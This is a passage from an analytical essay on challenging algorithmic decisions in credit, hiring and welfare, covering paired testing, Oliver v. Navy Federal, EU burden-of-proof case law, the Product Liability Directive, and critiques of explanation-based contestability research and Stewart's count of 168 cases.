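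Researchers and civil rights groups run such experiments deliberately, a method known as paired testing. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers nearly 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with typically Black names. Housing groups send pairs of testers to ask about the same apartment. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a company that had allegedly lied to her about whether apartments were available, even though she never meant to rent one.

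A tester needs no access to the software, but she must guess which fact to change and be able to change it. The iTutorGroup applicant could, because she typed in her own birth date. A borrower can't do the same with her credit history, because the lender gets it from a credit bureau, and lying to a bank to get a loan is a federal crime. An applicant to an employer that uses Workday could leave out her graduation year and apply again, but the second application might reach a different recruiter or arrive after the job had been filled.

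The pair of applications showed that the birth date probably mattered to this applicant's result, but not that the company had separate age cut-offs for women and men, or that it had turned away 200 people. The EEOC presumably learned that by investigating, since it can demand an employer's records. Without the agency, she would have had a strong case of her own but no easy way to find the other rejected applicants.

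### Public mortgage data and Navy Federal

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most sizeable American mortgage lenders to report what they do with applications, so researchers can study lending decisions without posing as borrowers. The public data omits names but includes each applicant's race and income and the outcome of the application. It is one of the few sources of outcome data about private companies that anyone can download.

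In December 2023 CNN used public mortgage data to examine Navy Federal, the largest credit union in the United States, which serves members of the military and their families. In 2022 Navy Federal had approved more than 75% of white applicants, nearly 70% of Asian applicants and less than 50% of Black applicants for new conventional home-purchase mortgages. Laquita Oliver sued on 17 December, three days after CNN published its report, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union*. Others followed, and the combined complaint had nine plaintiffs, eight of them Black and one Latino. According to Orrick (2024), the complaint drew on three independent reports that used the public data for 2019 to 2022.

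The nine plaintiffs who sued Navy Federal Credit Union did not know how it decided who got a loan. They alleged that every applicant filled in the same form and that the credit union ran the answers through an underwriting algorithm whose variables and weights it kept secret. In May 2024, Judge Leonie Brinkema found these allegations enough for a disparate-impact claim. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim because nothing in the complaint plausibly showed intent, and she did not let the plaintiffs represent other applicants.

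They appealed on that last point and partly won in February 2026. In the Fourth Circuit's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union*, the federal appeals court for the region agreed that the applicants' loans and finances were too varied for a class action for damages. But it held that Brinkema had acted too soon in ruling out a class that wanted only a change in Navy Federal's practices. If one algorithm assessed everybody, some questions had the same answer for the whole class:

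- Does Navy Federal really use a single algorithm for every kind of mortgage?
- Does that algorithm cause the racial disparities?
- If it does, does Navy Federal have a justification?

Secrecy arguably helped the plaintiffs here, because only Navy Federal could answer the first question, which made it hard to rule out a class before discovery. One judge would have rejected both classes. The appeal concerned only who could sue together, not whether Navy Federal had discriminated. In April 2026 Navy Federal obtained an extension until 9 June to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al* (2026).

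The public data may not be enough to prove that a lender discriminated by race, because they leave out credit scores, cash deposits and the applicant's history with the lender. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 700 and refuses everyone else. If 750 of 1,000 white applicants and 490 of 1,000 Black applicants reach 700, the approval rates are 75% and 49%, even though the lender has not looked at anyone's race. An outsider with only the approval rates cannot tell this lender from one that marks Black applicants down.

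The first lender's cut-off could still have an unlawful disparate impact. But the plaintiffs have to identify the policy that causes the disparity, and they probably need Navy Federal's own records to do that. The credit union regulator found in 2022 that credit unions in general were between 1.2 and 1.9 times as likely to refuse minority applicants as white ones. It similarly warned against treating this as evidence of discrimination, because important information about credit risk was missing.

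Public data got these plaintiffs past the stage at which Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday failed. The approach works only where a legislature has forced an industry to publish its results, which Congress has not done for hiring software or tenant screening. It also requires a law that attaches consequences to a disparity, and US federal agencies have moved to remove disparate impact from their regulations. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two more organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over the federal rule that removed it from the regulation on equal credit. The housing department has also proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026).

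### When silence counts against an employer

EU discrimination law can make up for missing information by shifting the burden of proof. But an employer who reveals nothing may prevent a claimant from establishing the facts that would raise a presumption of discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with this problem in three main cases.

The first challenge, in 1989, concerned Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. It paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements based on criteria such as flexibility, training and seniority. Workers knew what they earned but not how the company had applied these criteria to them. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average. The judges held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of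 employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

The same approach should work just as well if a computer calculates the supplements. The union did not need the formula, and Danfoss could not benefit from nobody understanding it. But the union did need outcome data, which it could collect because it had access to the wages of a large group. An individual job applicant has no comparable access.

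Patrick Kelly, a teacher, applied unsuccessfully for a vocational course at University College Dublin. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU*, he believed he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman who was offered a place, and he asked an Irish court to order the university to disclose information about his competitors. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU rules on the burden of proof gave him no right to that information. It added that a refusal to disclose could still undermine the purpose of those rules, and left the national court to decide whether that had happened.

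Galina Meister's case, decided a year later, established that refusing to disclose information could count against an employer. Meister, a Russian systems engineer with a qualification that Germany recognised, applied to Speech Design for a job as a software developer. The company rejected her without an interview, then advertised the job again and rejected her second application too, according to Personnel Today's *Legal Opinion*. She suspected discrimination on grounds of sex, age and origin, but the company would not tell her whether it had hired anyone or why.

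The judges held that she had no right to know, but that refusing all access "may be one of the factors" a court considers when deciding whether to presume discrimination, according to the press release *Judgment in Case C-415/10* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012). Other factors in her favour were that Speech Design did not dispute her qualifications and had twice declined to interview her.

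Meister then lost in Germany. According to The National Law Review, the Federal Labour Court found no other evidence of discrimination and held that the company's silence could not establish a presumption by itself. Silence strengthens a claim that is already supported by other evidence, such as an average pay gap or a pair of applications with different birth dates. The approach is therefore weak for a person refused by software who has only the rejection to show, since that person is in roughly the same position as Meister.

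The result is defensible from the employer's side. A company that receives 500 applications for one job rejects 499 people. If silence alone obliged it to justify a rejection, it would have to defend hundreds of decisions or give the successful candidate's file to everyone who asked. Still, the ruling gives a badly advised employer less reason to explain itself than it seems to, because staying silent worked for Speech Design.

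The EU has since partly closed this gap in cases about pay. The Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by June 2026, entitles workers to know the average pay of men and women doing the same work as them. If an employer ignores its transparency duties, it generally has to prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has not shown a pay gap. Workers therefore have much stronger protection against an employer's silence than Meister had, but the directive does not entitle a rejected applicant to know why she was rejected.

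### The new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

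An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

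Suppose an app tells a diabetic woman to take three times her usual dose of insulin and she ends up in hospital. Her medical records and a screenshot of the recommendation would probably make her claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to produce its test results and the log of how the app calculated the dose. If the developer refuses, she no longer has to find the fault in the software.

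Even if the developer cooperates, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. This goes further than *Meister*, where a refusal to disclose information was only one factor. It also helps where disclosure alone cannot, because an expert may study a complex model and still not find out what went wrong.

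The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it does not help someone who has lost a loan or a job. If the same woman's insurer used AI to refuse her a policy, she could not use these rules to find out why.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might also have helped her. It covered claims that depend on someone being at fault, and the Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. She would still have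 had to show that national law entitled her to compensation.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Companies had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Those rules leave a gap for someone rejected for a job by software. She may have a right to an explanation, but no EU rule on AI requires a court to presume anything if the employer withholds its records.

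## Explanations or evidence: a formal analysis and a count of 168 cases

The value of a right to an explanation depends on what an explanation can prove. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) analyses this question mathematically, while Stewart counts the results of 168 legal cases. Both conclude that explanations are not enough, but the mathematical argument is sounder.

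### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a lender by its own goal of lending to people who will repay. Since the lender cannot know who will, it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and lends if the estimate is above a threshold.

A refusal is *normatively contestable* if the applicant would have repaid. It is *epistemically contestable* if her true chance of repaying, given the correct version of the facts the lender considers, was above the lender's threshold. The lender should lend if p(x) > τ, where x stands for the true facts about her, p(x) for her true chance of repaying and τ for the threshold. In practice it lends if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ stands for the facts in its records and p̂ for its model's estimate. The two tests can give different results because the records or the model can be wrong.

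A refusal can be wrong about whether an applicant would repay but still be normatively right. For example, refusing an applicant with a 10% chance of repaying is reasonable, even if she would have won the lottery and repaid. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so she can seldom prove that the refusal was normatively wrong.

These definitions exclude some important complaints about the lender's standards, such as an applicant's objection that the threshold is too strict or that the lender discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues leave these out deliberately.

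### Why an explanation may point to somebody else's case

Suppose a lender knows only one thing about each applicant, a savings score between 0 and 1, and this score happens to equal her true chance of repaying. The threshold is 0.5. The lender's model is badly wrong. It doubles scores below 0.5, and for higher scores it doubles the distance from 1. (Freiesleben and colleagues use these formulas, but the savings score and the applicants are invented.)

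| Applicant | True chance | Right decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Ana's near neighbour | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Lend |
| Beth's near neighbour | 0.74 | Lend | 0.52 | Lend |
| Beth | 0.80 | Lend | 0.40 | Refuse |

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have reversed a decision. Ana learns that she would have got the loan with a score of 0.26, and Beth that she would have got it with 0.74. Each can object that the lender treats her differently from a nearly identical applicant. If she and that applicant deserve the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the explanation does not show which. In this example, the lender should have approved Beth, but it was right to refuse Ana and should also have refused an applicant with 0.26.

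LIME and Anchors, two other popular methods, have the same limitation. LIME fits a straight line to the model's estimates for similar applicants, to show whether each fact raises or lowers them. For someone with a score of 0.60, the line slopes downwards, so saving more appears to make her a worse risk. This is clearly a fault in the model, but the model still correctly lends to everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. Anchors looks for a rule that nearly always produces the same decision for similar applicants, such as "lend to anyone between 0.25 and 0.75". Anyone who knows that scores below 0.5 don't justify a loan can see that this rule is wrong, but an applicant with 0.55 still got the right decision.

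Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, even if a person's intuition about how the system should behave is correct, a conflict between that intuition and the explanation shows only that there is an error somewhere among cases similar to hers.

They also give an example from real data, though their proof does not depend on it. They trained a model on 800 of 1,000 German credit records and tested it on the other 200. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. But the model was poor. It classified 68% of the test applicants correctly, and since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have worked slightly better. A competent lender's model should produce fewer such results.

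### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

#### Wrong inputs

Suppose the lender recorded Ana's score as 0.20 when it was really 0.60. The model's estimate for 0.60 is 0.80, well above the threshold. If she can prove the true score, the lender can keep refusing her only by rejecting its own model.

To make this argument she needs a copy of her data and a way to run the corrected figure through the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. This access doesn't protect her from faults in the model. If her true score were 0.80, the model would wrongly refuse her again.

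#### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. With different choices, the same data and method can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but leads to different decisions about some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the lender trains ten equally good models, and three of them would approve Ana's loan. If approval is right, seven models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, three are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, that chance is at least as large as the share of models that give the less common answer.

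Ana's true chance of repaying is 0.20, so the seven models that refuse her are right, and the lender used one of them. Her refusal therefore does not have a 30% chance of being wrong. The models' disagreement shows that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for someone to look at her file but a weaker reason to give her the loan. Even if all ten agreed, that would be weak evidence that they were right, because models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

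#### Overlooked facts

Ana may have signed a contract for a well-paid job, a fact the model does not consider. If 70% of people with her savings and such a contract repay, the refusal was right given her savings alone but wrong once the contract is taken into account. Freiesleben and colleagues think she should be able to submit the contract as evidence, though she would have to persuade the lender that it matters enough.

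They support this with a proof that considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender's estimates are accurate. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender requires a 0.8 chance of repayment and has 100 applicants, of whom 85 would repay. Knowing nothing else, it lends to all of them and makes 15 mistakes. Then it learns a fact that splits them into two groups of 50. In the first group 39 would repay (78%), and in the second 46 would (92%). The lender now refuses the first group and makes 43 mistakes, 39 of which are refusals of people who would have repaid.

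The lender is still better off, because it has 11 fewer defaults and its strict threshold implies that one default is as bad as four lost customers. But more information can help a lender while harming many of its applicants. The argument for letting Ana submit a fact in her favour is much stronger than the one for letting the lender collect more data about everyone.

#### A right to this evidence

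Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view could cover overlooked facts, and the right to an explanation could cover what-if access and disagreement between models. The EU's Court of Justice has not read the GDPR that broadly. In the case of the refused phone contract, it suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation cannot by itself show whether refusing her was wrong.

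### What counterfactuals are good for

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) find counterfactual explanations more useful than Freiesleben and colleagues do, largely because they apply a lower standard. Huang and Grote ask whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision.

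Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, where counterfactuals work best. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she may need nothing more to demand a review. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, had a harder case after failing personality tests for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness caused the poor result and did not affect his work. He had reports on his work from earlier jobs.

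Even for discrimination, one counterfactual may not be enough. A system that rejects a black woman might also have rejected her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accepted her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of ten characteristics would take 1,023 tests.

Counterfactuals help less when a generally accurate model fits one person badly. In one example from the paper, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue probably does not apply to him. He could use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction only if he knew enough medicine to recognize this.

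Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain data errors. A bank might reject a mortgage applicant using the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If it told her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough, and she knew hers was 30%, she would discover the mistake. But the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would not reveal the error. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

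An organisation can also choose a counterfactual that hides the problem. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose several questions themselves, with help from case workers who know the system and the law. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and that repeated questions could reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model.

### What Stewart counted

Stewart looks at what happens in practice. He collected cases from 2012 to 2025 by searching legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaigners' lists. The cases cover employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits, credit and online platforms.

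He coded access as full if the challengers obtained the system's inputs and outputs and either its logic or enough comparable cases. He coded it as partial if they had outputs or could infer patterns but lacked the inputs or the logic, and as none if the system stayed opaque throughout. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the claimant, an injunction or a formal regulatory finding against the defendant.

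| Access | Succeeded | Failed | Pending | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The six failures with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from much liability for what their users post. In the only success without access, public and political pressure led California to reverse mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits system.

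The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference to the success rate. Among cases with access, it was 94% with a detailed explanation, 92% with a partial one and 94% with none. All four cases that had a detailed explanation but no access failed, though four cases are too few to show much.

Stewart calls the result "diagnostic rather than causal" and does not claim that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in court records. Claimants may drop a case when the documents reveal nothing wrong, and defendants often settle when the documents look bad for them. Claimants with strong cases may also be more likely both to obtain documents and to win.

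### How the coding helps produce the gap

The coding also creates problems, starting with the order of events. A US claimant who loses on a motion to dismiss has usually not reached discovery, so she has no access *because* she lost. Three of the failures without access on Stewart's list were claims by Uber and Lyft drivers in which evidence about the software could not have mattered, because the claims were blocked by arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

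The rule for borderline cases may also have produced the result. Stewart coded challengers' access as partial if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as none if their claims stayed general. But specific claims are more likely to succeed anyway. Derek Mobley's second complaint against Workday was more specific than his first mainly because he added details from his own job applications. Under Stewart's rule, those details could have counted as better access even though Workday had revealed nothing.

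In some of the listed cases, the claimants were asking for access, so getting it counts as success and cannot also predict it. For example, Italian teachers obtained source code, and a French court ordered the disclosure of an unemployment agency's algorithm.

Regulators' cases have a similar problem. Stewart looked for consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings. Nearly all of these count as successes under his definition, and regulators can demand a company's records. Two complaints to the Federal Trade Commission that led to no action count as failures without access.

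Stewart coded every case himself. He recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47. This shows he was consistent, but he could have made the same mistakes both times.

Pending cases add more uncertainty, since most of the cases without access were still unresolved. If every pending case with access failed and every pending case without it succeeded, the success rates would be 72% with access (101 of 140) and 64% without it (18 of 28). That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the 9% success rate without access depends on 11 resolved cases.

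The text and the appendix are also inconsistent. The entries in the appendix add up to 94 successes in 101 resolved cases with access and 1 success in 14 without it. The text describes disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the appendix lists all three as cases without access. The text also describes a Belgian case about Deliveroo riders as a failure, while the appendix lists it as a success.

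### Wakefield, Pickett and Perdue

Some entries conflict with the judgments. Stewart lists *People v. Wakefield* as a 2024 success in which New York's highest court required disclosure of the source code of a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool. In the opinion by Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), the court considered a different program, TrueAllele, and refused access to its code.

Police found mixed DNA on a cord used to strangle a man. TrueAllele, a program that separates such mixtures statistically, calculated that John Wakefield was 5.88 billion times more likely to have contributed than an unrelated black person. Wakefield wanted the source code, which the program's developer, Cybergenetics, treated as a trade secret. The court reasoned that about 25 validation studies supported the method, and that the code mattered more to the separate question of whether the program had worked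 as intended. It also held that he had not properly shown a particular need for the code.

Tests on samples whose contributors are known may well be better evidence of general reliability than 170,000 lines of code, but they cannot rule out a mistake in one defendant's analysis, which is the problem the Houston teachers had with their scores. In this case, Wakefield's own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was in the mixture on the cord. Judge Jenny Rivera thought the trial court should not have admitted the results without independent scrutiny of the code, but she voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. According to New York Appellate Digest (2022), it is still undecided whether a future defendant could see the code under a protective order.

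A New Jersey defendant did obtain such an order. Stewart dates *State v. Pickett* to 2020, but the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court decided *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) in February 2021. The trial court had refused access to TrueAllele's code, and the appeal court told it to order disclosure under a protective order, LexBlog reports. An independent expert could then examine the code before the hearing on whether the DNA evidence was admissible, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The judges weighed Pickett's need for the code against the company's trade secrets and suggested penalties for leaks, including criminal contempt (Criminal Legal News). Stewart classifies the case as full access and a success, which is fair if disclosure was the aim, but the appeal court did not decide whether the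 DNA result was reliable.

Stewart also lists a 2012 challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system as one that failed without access to information. He doesn't name the case, but the state, system and year match *Perdue v. Gargano*, which the claimants largely won. The ACLU describes letters telling people they had "failed to cooperate" with a process that could require 20 to 30 documents. The letters did not say which document was missing.

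The Indiana Supreme Court ruled that these notices violated due process, but that the state could refuse food stamps to applicants who failed to cooperate. Sheila Perdue, who had disabilities, was entitled to reasonable accommodations but not necessarily to a caseworker (*Perdue v. Gargano*, 2012, Justia). The ACLU of Indiana credits the ruling with changing how the agency handled applications, although an ACLU lawyer said at the time that the problem persisted (IBJ).

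This case is also awkward for Stewart's larger argument. If an applicant received a letter that read "We did not receive your March bank statement," she would have only an explanation, but she would know exactly what to send. When the problem is that simple and she has the missing evidence, a good explanation may be all she needs.

Two cases described earlier also look miscoded. Stewart codes the SyRI case as full access, although the Dutch government lost largely because it withheld the risk model. He codes Eric Loomis's case as no access, although Loomis saw his risk scores, which the appendix counts as partial access.

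Suppose we count SyRI and *Perdue* as successes without access, and *Loomis* and *Wakefield* as failures with partial access. (Wakefield's lawyers had received about 1,500 pages of documents.) The appendix's success rates then become 91% with access (92 of 101) and 21% without (3 of 14). The gap is still wide, but changing four entries has tripled the success rate without access.

### A right to test the system

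Stewart's main proposal, which does not depend on his count, is that people should be able to submit altered inputs and see what changes. Freiesleben and colleagues want this too, as do Huang and Grote. Under Stewart's scheme, called counterfactual interrogation, someone refused by an algorithmic system would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of it. She could run up to 50 queries and see the resulting scores and rankings, but not the model's internals. The organisation would have to run these queries on the version that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour.

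In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which is good evidence that the system penalises age. Replacing two older programming technologies on her CV with newer ones gives a score of 0.69, but this is much weaker evidence because an employer may reasonably want people who know the newer tools. Stewart accepts that someone would have to judge whether two inputs are equivalent.

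By Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, neither test proves that the employer should have interviewed Maria. Stewart answers that a large enough change would give Maria grounds for appeal and require the employer to justify the difference. Shifting the burden to the employer may matter as much as the testing, because the employer could otherwise ignore her results.

The main objection is that people would use the tests to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a model with many inputs, and that fair housing groups have used matched testers since 1968 without the feared manipulation. For fraud detection and national security, licensed representatives would do the testing.

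His reply is convincing for complex models but weaker for simple cut-offs. Someone could find an income limit between $0 and $10,000 to within $10 in ten queries by halving the range each time. A lender can protect itself by checking payslips, but a benefits agency might reasonably worry about people who report just under the limit. The housing comparison is also imperfect, because testers look for discrimination and don't use what they learn to get a home for themselves.

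The applicant who sent iTutorGroup a second birth date ran a test like this on her own. A formal right would also let people who cannot change the data themselves, such as borrowers, run such tests. But companies could cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers have done in emissions tests. Stewart wants regulators to run surprise audits and punish any difference between the two versions, so Maria would still depend on a regulator to make sure her tests were genuine.
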